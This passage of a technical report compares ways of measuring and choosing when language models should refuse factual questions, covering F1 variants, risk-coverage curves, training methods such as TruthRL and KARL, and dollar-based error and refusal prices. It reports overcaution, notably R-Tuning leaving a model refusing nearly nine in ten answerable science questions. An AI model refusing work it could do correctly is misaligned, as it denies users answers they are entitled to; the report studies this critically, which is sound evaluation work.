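100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

so a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. The prompt instructs models to answer only if they are confident and says that refusing is better than being wrong, but it doesn't state the penalty. Partially correct answers earn nothing and cost nothing, the same as refusals.

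When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues note as a limitation that a model that refused every question would have come fourth, though they add that this is rare in practice, since even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. The result follows from the penalty for wrong answers. If one wrong answer cancels one right answer, a model that is wrong more often than right does more harm than good and would do better to refuse every question. A lower penalty would suit any use for which that conclusion seems absurd.

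A fixed penalty makes explicit how much a wrong answer counts, but the result is still a single number. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led the index with a score of 4.8 and answered 36% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 answered 39% correctly, but its hallucination rate of 64% implies an index of about zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to its low hallucination rate, and OpenAI's and xAI's positions mainly to higher accuracy. A model can therefore raise its score by answering more questions correctly or by guessing less, and the index does not show which it did.

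On AA-Omniscience v1.1, the current edition, a different model leads on each of the three measures. According to Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index (now called the net score), at 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but is not among the top three on net score, which implies that it answers at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

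These figures imply that Carbon, with a hallucination rate of 11%, gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Fable gets about 68% right and 22% wrong. If partially correct answers are treated as refusals, both models have an F1 of about 0.72. But Carbon is 8 points ahead on the net score, and Fable is about 9 points ahead on accuracy. Fable suits users who value 9 more right answers per 100 questions above avoiding 17 more wrong ones, and Carbon suits most others.

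Scores from different editions are not comparable. Artificial Analysis removed questions from v1.1 that had become too easy, so most models now score lower even though they have not become worse.

A composite score can make the penalty for errors even harder to see. In version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, AA-Omniscience accuracy contributes 10% of the score and the "non-hallucination rate" contributes 5% (Raschka, 2026). If the non-hallucination rate is one minus the hallucination rate, a program that refused every question would earn 5 of these 15 points, as many as a model that answered everything and got half of it right.

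With these weights, the number of right answers needed to offset one error depends on the model's results in a complicated way. For a model with Carbon's shares, it is about 1.4. For a model with Fable's, replacing a refusal with a right answer would barely raise the score, because it also shrinks the denominator of the hallucination rate, and the resulting rise in that rate nearly cancels the gain in accuracy. It is hard to believe anyone intended this. The problem affects only a small part of the index, but someone reading the overall ranking would have no way to notice it.

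### Recall relative to the original model

Altinisik and colleagues propose a different F1 for comparing ways of making the same model refuse. Their Hallucination F1 combines precision with recall over known questions. If *K* is the share of questions that count as known,

Hallucination F1 = 2*C*/(*A* + *K*)

This is the SimpleQA formula with *K* in place of 1. Refusing a question the original model got wrong no longer counts against recall, so scores are higher. The implied penalty for an error is still F/(2 − F), where F is the score, so the penalty is higher too.

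The table gives both scores on TriviaQA for models trained with knowledge probing and with VeriFY. The SimpleQA-style scores are calculated from the paper's shares. The paper gives no Hallucination F1 for the original models, so the table's values for them are based on the assumption that they never refuse a question they would have answered correctly.

| Model | Training | SimpleQA-style F1 | Hallucination F1 |
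|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 0.774 | 0.875 |
| | Knowledge probing | 0.751 | 0.864 |
| | VeriFY | 0.808 | 0.911 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 0.673 | 0.806 |
| | Knowledge probing | 0.658 | 0.828 |
| | VeriFY | 0.714 | 0.875 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.821 | 0.915 |
| | Knowledge probing | 0.781 | 0.885 |
| | VeriFY | 0.810 | 0.903 |

Knowledge probing lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score under the SimpleQA formula but raised its Hallucination F1. The model lost 0.58 right answers for each error it avoided. Avoiding one error makes up for losing 0.51 right answers under the SimpleQA formula and 0.68 under Hallucination F1.

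The results for Llama-3.1-8B also look different once the original model is included. VeriFY beats knowledge probing on both versions of F1, as the paper reports, but the original model, with neither kind of training, beats them both. The trained versions lost at least one right answer for each error they avoided. A user for whom errors are especially harmful might still prefer a trained version.

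Like F1, Hallucination F1 can give a model that guesses a higher score than one that refuses more often. Altinisik and colleagues trained one version of Gemma-2-9B on examples generated by Qwen2.5-7B, a model from a different family. They conclude that such examples fail to teach a model when to refuse, and this version refused only 1.5% of the questions. About 20% of its answers were wrong, compared with 10% for the version trained with knowledge probing. Its Hallucination F1 was still higher, 0.887 against 0.864, because it withheld almost no correct answers.

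Hallucination F1 is suitable only for comparing versions of the same model, which is how the paper uses it. Suppose a weak model can answer 100 of 1,000 questions correctly. After training, it still answers those 100 correctly, gets 10 others wrong and refuses the remaining 890. Its Hallucination F1 would be 0.95, higher than any in the table, while its SimpleQA-style F1 would be 0.18. The 0.95 fairly reflects the training, which preserved every correct answer and left few errors, but it doesn't measure whether the model is useful.

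### When to use F1, and what to report with it

F1 still has advantages as a summary. A system can get a good hallucination rate by refusing everything, but not a good F1. Unlike accuracy, F1 rewards a model for refusing the questions it is least likely to get right. It also doesn't require deciding how bad an error is, which suits the designers of a general benchmark, who can't know how people will use the models. Wei and colleagues argue that a single number is useful in practice even when it is imperfect. Yona and colleagues recommend tracking recall and precision together and using F1 or the Omniscience Index to summarise them.

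Large changes in F1 can also be informative. A perfect filter removes every error and keeps every right answer, which makes coverage equal to *C* and F1 equal to 2*C*/(1 + *C*), the highest F1 that filtering can reach. This limit is 0.82 in the 1,000-question example and 0.66 for GPT-5 on SimpleQA. If a method raises F1 above the original model's limit, the system must be giving right answers that it didn't give before. Small changes are much harder to interpret. For instance, the generally higher F-scores that Siddiqui and colleagues report for their soft prompts could come from fewer errors, or from more answers with more errors among them.

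The most important number to report alongside F1 is coverage (*A*), the share of questions the model answers. If no answers are partially correct, readers can use F1 and coverage to calculate the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals. The share of right answers is F1 × (1 + *A*)/2, the share of wrong answers is *A* minus that, and the share of refusals is 1 − *A*. Publishing all three shares saves readers the calculation and lets them subtract whatever penalty for wrong answers fits their own use.

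A paper that proposes a way to make a model refuse more should give the same shares for the original model, since the model's F1 may have been higher before the change. It should also report how many of the withheld answers would have been right. Even with these figures, a policy may make fewer errors only because it refuses more often. Ruling this out requires comparing policies at matched coverage.

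## How to tell a better refusal policy from a more cautious one

Yona and colleagues argue that many published reductions in hallucinations come only from refusing more often, not from getting better at choosing which questions to refuse. They want researchers to show that a new method gives more right answers than the old one at the same error rate. That requires knowing how a system performs at every level of caution, not only the level its developer chose.

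### The risk–coverage curve

To draw a risk–coverage curve, we rank a system's answers from most to least confident and let them through one at a time. At each step, we plot the risk, which is the error rate of the answers let through so far, against the coverage, which is the share of all answers let through. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits the curve to El-Yaniv and colleagues, who studied classifiers that can decline to answer.

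The table gives five points on the curve for the 1,000-question example, taking the answers within each group in random order.

| Questions answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 20 | 5% |
| A and half of B | 55% | 65 | 12% |
| A and B | 70% | 110 | 16% |
| A, B and half of C | 85% | 205 | 24% |
| All | 100% | 300 | 30% |

Changing the threshold moves the system along this curve. Risk falls from 30% to 5% as the system becomes more cautious, but its ranking of the answers stays the same. A system that ranked its answers more accurately would have a lower curve, with fewer errors at the same coverage. If a system refused questions at random, the curve would be a flat line at 30%.

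The area under the curve is the average risk over all coverages from 0% to 100%. In the example it is about 0.125, compared with 0.30 for random refusals and 0.05 for a perfect ranking. Even a perfect ranking has an area above zero, because above 70% coverage the system has only wrong answers left to add.

The area under the risk–coverage curve depends on both how many answers are right and how well confidence ranks them, whereas AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, measures only the ranking. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, for two models of equal accuracy, one has the better risk–coverage curve throughout if and only if it also has the better ROC curve throughout. If the models differ in accuracy, the two measures can rank them differently. When Zhang and colleagues trained models to answer more accurately, the risk–coverage area improved in 28 of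 36 configurations, often while AUROC got worse.

The area under the risk-coverage curve gives too much weight to confident errors, according to Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. An error near the top of the confidence ranking counts at almost every coverage, including the low ones, where few other answers dilute it. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) expresses the area as a weighted error rate, in which an error's weight grows logarithmically with its place in the ranking. With 1,000 answers, an error in the most confident one adds about eleven times as much to the area as an error in the 500th.

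Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of wrong answers by all questions, instead of by attempted ones, before taking the area under the curve. The most confident error then counts only about twice as much as the 500th. In their tests of 13 ways to score a classifier's confidence, this change substantially altered the rankings on five of six datasets. The original measure, which gives more weight to confident errors, may still suit a developer who plans to answer only the questions a system is surest of.

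Either version of the area also averages over coverages that nobody would use. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) therefore reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage alongside the area. A plot of the whole curve, which Yona and colleagues recommend, lets readers find the risk at whatever coverage they need.

### One curve and one point

A system with an external threshold produces an answer to every question and shows only those that pass the threshold, so a developer can choose any coverage by moving it. A model trained to refuse produces no answer to the questions it refuses, so it has only one coverage and one risk, which is a single point on the plot.

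Zhang and colleagues show why such points are hard to compare. They imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. On 10,000 questions, the first gives 495 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and the second gives 7,200 right and 800 wrong. The first has the lower hallucination rate and the second has the higher accuracy, but you can't tell from either figure which model has the better refusal policy. If the second answered only the 5% of questions on which its confidence was highest, it might also get 99% right, and the first would then have no advantage. If it got only 95% right, the first would be better at identifying the questions it can answer correctly.

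The solution is to compare the two systems' risk at the same coverage. One counts the trained model's answers, takes the same number of the thresholded system's most confident answers, and compares the errors. The comparison has to use the trained model's coverage because that model has only one coverage level.

A developer could also add a threshold to the trained model, but that would only make it refuse more. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-8B trained with TruthRL, which scores a refusal midway between a right answer and an error. They compared it with Qwen3-8B trained only for accuracy, also with a threshold. On two question sets, the TruthRL model was competitive and sometimes better at low coverage, but the accuracy-trained model was better at higher coverage. Which system is better therefore depends on what share of the questions it has to answer.

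Retraining with a different reward does not fill in the missing part of the curve either. With Qwen2.5-7B, coverage stayed near 100% when a refusal scored −1, the same as a wrong answer. Coverage dropped abruptly when the refusal score was raised to −0.9, and raising it further, up to 0, changed coverage only slightly or inconsistently.

### Better answers or better refusals

Two systems built from the same model can have different risks at the same coverage for only two reasons. One may give better answers, or it may be better at refusing the questions it would get wrong. Zhang and colleagues separate these effects with an exact formula:

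*r* = *r*₀/*c* − *g* − *d* × (1 − *c*)/*c*

where *r* is the risk at coverage *c*, and *r*₀ is the original model's risk when it answers everything. Answering ability, *g*, is the number of wrong answers that became right minus the number of right answers that became wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. Distinguishing ability, *d*, is the share of refused questions that the original model would have got wrong.

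In the 1,000-question example, refusing group C leaves the other answers unchanged, so *g* is zero. The original model would have got 190 of the 300 refused questions wrong, so *d* is 63%. The formula gives

0.30/0.70 − 0 − 0.633 × 0.30/0.70 = 0.157

which matches the 110 errors in 700 answers.

Suppose a new version of the model also answers 700 questions but gets only 75 of them wrong. The table shows two ways this could happen.

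| Version | Wrong answers corrected | Wrong answers refused | Right answers refused | *g* | *d* | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing group C | 0 | 190 | 110 | 0% | 63% | 15.7% |
| Better answers | 35 | 190 | 110 | 5% | 63% | 10.7% |
| Better refusals | 0 | 225 | 75 | 0% | 75% | 10.7% |

Both new versions give 625 right answers and 75 wrong ones, so they have the same precision, recall and F1, even though only the last version has become better at refusing.

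A distinguishing ability score should be compared with the score for random refusals, which would be 30% in this example and 80% on a test where the original model is wrong 80% of the time. The score is also based on the original model's answers, since the trained model gives none when it refuses. If training taught the model a new fact and it still refused the question, the refusal would count as good.

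### TruthRL against a threshold

Zhang and colleagues used the formula to compare TruthRL with thresholds on the original models. The table shows distinguishing ability, measured at TruthRL's coverage in each case and averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions.

| Method | Refused questions the original model got wrong |
|---|---|
| Threshold on the probability of the answer's words | 59.47% |
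| Threshold on the model's estimate that its answer is true | 74.84% |
| Threshold on semantic entropy | 84.64% |
| TruthRL | 84.29% |

TruthRL refused far more accurately than a threshold on word probabilities. But semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers vary in meaning, matched TruthRL's refusal accuracy without any training. TruthRL still had the lower risk on average because its answers were better. Its answering ability was positive in all nine settings and averaged 5.07%, while a threshold doesn't change the answers.

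With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, TruthRL and the threshold on semantic entropy both answered 72.7% of the questions. TruthRL got 16.2% of its answers wrong, compared with 22.1% for the threshold. Better answers lowered TruthRL's error rate by 6.1 points relative to the threshold's, and slightly worse refusals raised it by 0.2. The threshold on word probabilities did barely better than chance, with a distinguishing ability of 44%, compared with about 40% for random refusals. A researcher who compared TruthRL only with that baseline would have greatly overestimated how much it had learned about when to refuse.

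If TruthRL's advantage comes from better answers, a developer could train a model for accuracy alone and use a threshold to decide when it refuses. Zhang and colleagues tested this by rewarding right answers and penalising everything else. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal state to estimate whether its answer is right. When both methods answered the same share of questions, this combination's mean risk was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's. Its risk was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three question sets and three refusal rewards.

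Most of that advantage came from Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering. On that model the combination won all nine comparisons, with a mean risk about 5 points lower. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B it won only eight of 18, with a mean risk 0.3 points higher. Using semantic entropy instead of the probe reduced the overall advantage to 0.17 points. The 27 comparisons also overlap heavily, because TruthRL's coverage hardly changed with the reward. The evidence therefore supports a clear advantage on Qwen3-8B and a rough tie on the other two models.

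Other forms of refusal training did worse, and on average had higher risk than simply adding a threshold to the original models. At matched coverage, R-Tuning, which fine-tunes on a model's own failures, had a mean risk 5.4 points higher than semantic-entropy thresholding. UCPO, which adapts the refusal reward during training, had a mean risk 7.3 points higher.

These results come from three open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, answering short factual questions from memory. Larger models, or models with access to documents, may behave differently. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 91% of a sample of 300. Nearly all its mistakes were right answers marked wrong. These mistakes were about equally common for each kind of training, so they probably raised every system's risk by a similar amount, but they make a difference of 1.5 points hard to rely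 on.

Matching coverage also leaves out how much computation each system needs to run. Semantic entropy required ten extra answers to every question, while TruthRL needs none. The probe takes little computation to run, but a developer must first collect answers marked right or wrong to train it.

### When one system is better at any error price

Two systems can sometimes be compared without matching their coverage. If one gives at least as many right answers as the other and fewer wrong ones, it is better no matter how harmful errors are.

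Robertson, Liang and colleagues report such a case in *KGHaluBench* (2026). Their benchmark asks a model for a 200-word overview of a randomly chosen person, place, work or other subject, including three specific facts. It checks whether the response is a refusal and, if not, compares it with a reference description and classifies it as aligned or hallucinated. They tested 25 models, each on ten sets of 150 questions.

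| Model | Aligned | Hallucinated | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.80% | 30.00% | 31.20% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.80% | 58.67% | 2.53% |

Gemma and Llama gave the same share of aligned responses, but Gemma hallucinated almost twice as often. To bring Gemma level with Llama, a filter would have to withhold nearly half of Gemma's hallucinated responses and none of its aligned ones.

Robertson and colleagues take the equal alignment to mean that the two models know about the same range of subjects. That does not follow, because Llama may also know some of the subjects it refused. Its advantage could come from greater knowledge, better refusals or both.

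An aligned response can also contain errors. Each was supposed to include three requested facts, and Llama got wrong or left out 52.5% of them, compared with 51.7% for Gemma. So Llama was better at avoiding responses that missed the subject altogether, but no better on the details. The automatic classification agreed with human judgement only 79% of the time, though the gap in hallucinations is probably too large for classification errors to explain.

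Two versions of one model can be compared in a similar way. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for refusing only if none of its sampled answers to a question was right. They first trained it for accuracy alone, on half of the data, to prevent an early collapse into refusal. On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B's right answers rose from 38.7% to 42.7%, and its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 16.7%.

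This improves on the original model by more than a filter could. But training for accuracy alone raised the share of right answers to 56.3%, so much of the improvement may come from better answering. KARL got about 28% of its answers wrong at 59% coverage. Zhang and colleagues achieved almost the same error rate at 57% coverage by adding a probe to an accuracy-trained version of the same model. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different graders and training samples, but it provides no evidence that learning to refuse added anything.

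The comparison between KARL and TruthRL also leaves open whether KARL has a better refusal policy or is only less cautious. Gao and colleagues report a better trade-off for KARL, based on a score that combines right answers, errors and refusals. But KARL gave more right answers and more wrong ones in all eight combinations of model and dataset. On Natural Questions with the Llama model, it gave 7.8 more right answers and 5.2 more wrong ones per 100 questions. A less cautious version of TruthRL might have done the same.

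### Damage to other tasks

A refusal policy that works well on one set of questions may worsen a model's performance on others. Yona and colleagues recommend testing for this "collateral damage" on a range of tasks, including well-known facts, reasoning and coding. The matched-coverage results for TruthRL can't show whether this happens, because each model was trained and tested on the same kind of questions.

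Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B only on Natural Questions and then gave it several other tests.

| Test | Training | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | None | 55.8% | 43.9% | 0.3% |
| | TruthRL | 39.0% | 4.0% | 57.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science) | None | 81.7% | 18.0% | 0.3% |
| | TruthRL | 71.9% | 10.0% | 18.1% |
| | R-Tuning | 10.3% | 1.9% | 87.8% |
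| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | None | 64.3% | 33.6% | 2.1% |
| | TruthRL | 53.4% | 18.5% | 28.1% |
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | None | 83.7% | 15.8% | 0.5% |
| | TruthRL | 85.5% | 11.5% | 3.0% |

R-Tuning made the model refuse nearly nine in ten of the science questions, most of which it could answer. Precision on the questions it still answered was 84%, barely above the original 82%, so its refusals were little better than random. The model lost more than four correct answers for each error it avoided.

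TruthRL did less harm, but on BIG-Bench Hard, which mostly tests reasoning rather than memory, it still lost 0.7 right answers for each error avoided. On GSM8K, a set of math problems, the model improved slightly, so a developer who checked only mathematics would have missed the damage. The check therefore needs to include several kinds of task.

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) ran a fuller check in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*. Their method finds how a model's internal activity differs between questions it usually gets right and questions it usually gets wrong, then trains part of one layer to exaggerate the difference. They measured refusals and accuracy on three sets of known questions, and ran four general tests before and after training. Scores on the tests of general knowledge, mathematics and advanced science changed by less than half a point, and the conversation score rose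 slightly.

The results on known questions were more mixed. Refusals fell slightly on TriviaQA and EntityQA, and accuracy changed little. On PopQA, refusals rose from 18% to 20% and accuracy fell from 91% to 85%, more than the stated margins of error would explain. Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that performance on known questions did not suffer. They count a question as known only if the model answers it correctly at least seven times in ten, so their check leaves out questions the model gets right about half the time, where withholding a right answer is harder to avoid.

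## What an error and a refusal cost

A comparison at matched coverage shows which of two systems is better at choosing which questions to refuse, but not how often either should refuse. That depends on how harmful a wrong answer is and how harmful a refusal is. A developer who knows both can work out which questions a system should answer. Estimating these harms is much harder, and the few published attempts deal mainly with errors.

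### The decision rule

Let a right answer be worth 1. A wrong answer costs *L*, the error price, and a refusal costs *r*, the refusal price, both measured in right answers. If the system's chance of being right is *p*, answering is worth on average

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *L* = *p*(1 + *L*) − *L*

and refusing is worth −*r*. Answering is therefore at least as good as refusing when *p*(1 + *L*) − *L* ≥ −*r*, or

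*p* ≥ (*L* − *r*)/(1 + *L*)

If refusals carry no penalty, the threshold becomes *L*/(1 + *L*), which was used earlier to find the error penalty implied by F1. Penalizing refusals lowers the threshold. With an error penalty of 3, for example, adding a refusal penalty of 1 lowers it from 75% to 50%. If the two penalties are equal, the threshold is zero and the system should answer every question. A reward for refusing, such as some of those tested with TruthRL, is a negative refusal penalty and raises the threshold.

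The rule is much older than language models. Kalai and colleagues trace the practice of penalising errors to a 1970 paper by Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) credits Chow and later researchers with showing that the best policy is to refuse whenever the chance of an error exceeds a fixed cutoff. In this report's notation, the cutoff is (1 + *r*)/(1 + *L*). Unlike the threshold implied by F1, it does not depend on how well the system does on other questions. The result assumes that the system's estimate of *p* is accurate, which is a separate problem.

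### A worked example in dollars

Suppose the 1,000 questions in the example come from a company's customers, and that a right answer is worth $5 to the company and a wrong one costs it $20. The error price is then 4. On average, the company gains $3.75 by answering a question from group A, loses $2.50 by answering one from group B, and loses $10.83 by answering one from group C.

| Policy | Total if a refusal costs $2 | Total if a refusal costs $3 |
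|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | −$2,500 | −$2,500 |
| Answer groups A and B | $150 | −$150 |
| Answer only group A | $300 | −$300 |
| Refuse everything | −$2,000 | −$3,000 |

At $2 per refusal, *r* is 0.4 and the threshold is 72%, just above group B's 70%, so the company should answer only group A. At $3, the threshold falls to 68%, so the company should also answer the 300 questions in group B.

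The company only needs to know which of three ranges the refusal price falls in. Answering only group A is best up to $2.50, answering A and B is best from $2.50 to $10.83, and answering everything is best above $10.83.

At $3, every policy loses money, but closing the system might lose more. If each customer who gets no answer costs the company $3, closing it would cost $3,000, the same as refusing every question.

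### The break-even error price

The rule requires a confidence estimate for each question. To judge a policy after the fact, it is enough to count what the policy changed. Refusing group C avoids 190 errors, loses 110 right answers and adds 300 refusals, so it pays when 190*L* is greater than 110 + 300*r*, or

*L* > (110 + 300*r*)/190

If a right answer is worth 1, the policy breaks even at an error penalty of 0.58 when refusals carry no penalty, and 1.37 when each refusal carries a penalty of 0.5. In general, a policy that loses *x* right answers for each error it avoids breaks even at an error penalty of *x* + *r*(1 + *x*), where *r* is the penalty for a refusal.

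The table applies this to the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA, using their rounded shares. The first price column also gives the number of right answers lost per error avoided.

| Policy | Break-even at *r* = 0 | At *r* = 0.5 | At *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing group C | 0.58 | 1.37 | 2.16 |
| Check on Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 1.29 | 2.05 |
| Check on GPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 1.47 |
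| Check on Grok 4 | 0.41 | 1.11 | 1.81 |
| Check on Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.60 |

Rounding matters most for Claude, whose figure of 0.30 could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.4. If refusals do no harm and an error does at least 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the check is worthwhile on all four models. If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, and a refusal does half that much harm, the check is still worthwhile on GPT-5 and probably on Claude, but not on Gemini or Grok.

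A policy can pass this test and still refuse too much. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a refusal 0 and an error −1.5. Answering all 1,000 questions then scores 250. Refusing both B and C raises the score to 350, but refusing only C raises it to 425. Refusing group B loses 210 right answers to avoid 90 errors, which improves the score only if the penalty for an error is more than about 2.3 points. A developer should therefore test each further batch of refusals separately.

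Some organisations set a limit on risk instead of choosing how to weigh errors against right answers, but a limit also implies a weighting. If the company in the example accepted no more than 10% wrong answers among those it gives, it could answer group A and 100 of the questions in group B. It would refuse the other 200, giving up 140 right answers to avoid 60 errors. If refusals count as neither good nor bad, that makes sense only when one error does more harm than 2.3 right answers do good.

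### Telling the model the price

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. They propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt so that the model can adjust how often it refuses.

They tested this on the same four models without the consistency check. Stating a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer raised the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones from 43% to 46% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 5% to 18% for GPT-5, from 2% to 22% for Grok 4 and from 7% to 14% for Claude Opus 4.5. The models refused more often as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below the zero they would have got by refusing every question.

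Stating the penalty for a wrong answer works in an exam, but Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely give a confidence threshold. Somebody else then has to estimate how much harm an error would do.

### An error price from malpractice claims

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, express these costs in dollars. They price an error at what the organisation deploying the model would pay to avoid it, and they price a refusal the same way. They also price delay, which matters for checks that need several answers to each question. The best system has the lowest expected total cost, including the cost of running the model.

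This framework counts a right answer as zero and measures the other outcomes as losses relative to it. In the example, the $20 error becomes $25 because the company also misses out on the $5 from a right answer, and the $2 refusal becomes $7 for the same reason. Ignoring running costs, answering is better when the chance of being right is above 1 − (refusal price / error price). Here that is 1 − 7/25, or 72%, the same threshold as before.

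Zellinger and Thomson estimate the cost of a wrong medical diagnosis from malpractice claims. A doctor faces a claim about once in 13.5 years, which they equate to 100,000 diagnoses. They assume that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong and that two-thirds of claims involve a real error, so about one error in 1,500 would lead to a claim. Dividing the mean payout of about $500,000 by 1,500 gives $333 per error. They introduce the estimate as "about $1,000" and later use a range of $100 to $1,000.

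The calculation leaves out harm to patients who never sue, who on these assumptions are 1,499 of every 1,500 misdiagnosed. It also leaves out legal fees, further treatment and damage to the organisation's reputation. However, it overstates payouts by assuming that every claim succeeds. The result also depends heavily on the assumed error rate. If one diagnosis in 20 were wrong instead of one in 100, the same payouts would be spread over five times as many errors, and the estimate would fall to $67 even though patients would be worse off. The $333 is therefore a rough estimate of a hospital's legal exposure, and it is probably far below the full cost of a wrong diagnosis.

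The price of an error is also not enough to set a confidence threshold for answering, because the threshold depends on the price of a refusal too, and Zellinger and Thomson give no worked estimate for that. Suppose a refused case costs $20 of a doctor's time. The threshold would be 80% if an error costs $100, 94% if it costs $333 and 98% if it costs $1,000. Zellinger and Thomson recommend calculating the best choice for a range of prices when the true ones are uncertain, which is good advice here. If a system's confidence is nearly always above 98% or below 80%, a more precise error price within this range would rarely change whether it should answer.

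In their experiments, they instead compare cheaper and more expensive models on mathematics problems. They conclude that organisations automating meaningful work should usually pay for the most capable model, because even the strongest reasoning models cost only about $0.01 to $0.10 per question. A more capable model can avoid errors without refusing, so it is worth considering before a stricter refusal threshold.

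### A separate price for every question

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assigns a penalty for error to each of 15,000 test questions. Half have answers and come from 17 existing datasets, including tests of medicine, law and coding. The other half come from AbstentionBench and call for a refusal, for example because they lack necessary information or contain a false premise. Asking for clarification or correcting the premise also counts as refusing.

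A right answer earns 1 point, and so does refusing a question that should be refused. A wrong answer loses the penalty set for that question, and refusing an answerable question loses 2 points. The final score, UtilityAUC, averages the points over every coverage level, then rescales the result so that 0 is the worst possible score and 1 is the best. It resembles the area under a risk–coverage curve.

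Lei and colleagues tested 20 models with extended reasoning switched off and a prompt that allowed refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol answered the most answerable questions correctly, but Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest UtilityAUC. The table's shares of wrong answers and unnecessary refusals are calculated from the paper's other figures.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions: right | 75.0% | 61.7% |
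| Answerable questions: wrong | 22.4% | 15.6% |
| Answerable questions: refused | 2.7% | 22.7% |
| Unanswerable questions: refused | 62.4% | 91.9% |
| UtilityAUC | 0.730 | 0.823 |

The paper concludes that models that are better at solving problems can be worse at deciding when to answer. That is true on this benchmark, but the result depends on three assumptions.

The share of unanswerable questions matters most. On the answerable half, Gemini gave 13 fewer right answers per 100 than GPT-5.6 Sol, made 7 fewer errors and refused 20 more questions. If the penalty for a refusal is 2 right answers, Gemini comes out ahead on this half only if the penalty for an error is at least about 8. If every error carried the benchmark's mean penalty of 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol would be slightly ahead on these questions, and Gemini's advantage would come entirely from the unanswerable half, where it refused 29 more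 questions per 100.

Few products are likely to receive as many unanswerable questions as answerable ones. With a penalty of 5.1 for every error, GPT-5.6 Sol would overtake Gemini on average points if fewer than about 9% of questions were unanswerable. With a penalty of 2, the threshold would be about 31%. These figures are rough because real penalties vary between questions. Lei and colleagues report that Gemini avoided more of the most heavily penalized errors, which would lower both percentages. A developer should find out how many unanswerable questions users ask before relying on the ranking.

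The refusal penalty of 2 is also a choice. Lei and colleagues set the median error penalty at 2 as well, citing research in which people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. On half of the questions, an error is therefore no worse than an unnecessary refusal. If such a question is answerable, the decision rule gives a threshold of zero or below, so a model should guess even if it has no idea. They recalculated the scores with refusal penalties from 0 to 64. The ranking changed little between 0.5 and 4, but noticeably from 8 and substantially from 16. As the penalty rose, the advantage shifted from cautious models to those that attempt more questions.

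Each error is weighted by how much harm it would do, as judged by language models. The models saw four questions at a time and chose the one where a wrong answer would do the most harm to an ordinary adult who relied on it, and the one where it would do the least. A statistical model converted about 18,750 of these comparisons into weights from 0.07 to 105. As a check, 25 postgraduate students judged 1,500 of the questions in the same way. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the models' ranking, so people and models broadly agreed about which errors are worse.

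Even when judges agree on which errors are worse, the statistical model's estimates of how much worse may be wrong. The model estimates the ratio of harm between two errors from the odds that judges pick one question over the other. If every judge agrees that a wrong drug dose is worse than a wrong film title, the ratio will be very large, whether the dose does ten times as much harm or ten thousand times. The ratios therefore measure how consistently judges rank the questions, and only indirectly how much harm an error would do.

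The tested models did not judge the consequences of an error or a refusal well on their own. Lei and colleagues prompted four of them to consider the possible harm before answering. Compared with no extra instruction, this raised UtilityAUC from 0.61 to 0.75 for DeepSeek V4 Flash but barely changed it for Qwen3.7 Plus, which gained much more from a plain hint that it could refuse. Extended reasoning helped some models and harmed others. With reasoning, MiMo V2.5 gave 13 more right answers per 100 answerable questions, but its UtilityAUC fell from 0.75 to 0.69 because it also answered far more questions that it should have refused.

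### Where the user goes next

A single refusal price is convenient, but the cost of a refusal depends on what the user does afterwards. Suppose the user turns to another source that is right with probability *q*, and consulting it costs *k* in time and effort. If the user accepts whatever that source provides, the original system should answer when

*p* ≥ *q* − *k*/(1 + *L*)

In the dollar example, suppose looking elsewhere costs $2. If the other source is right 90% of the time, the threshold is 82%, and the system should answer only group A. If the other source is right 30% of the time, the threshold is 22%, and the system should answer everything, including group C, because refusing would send users to an even less reliable source.

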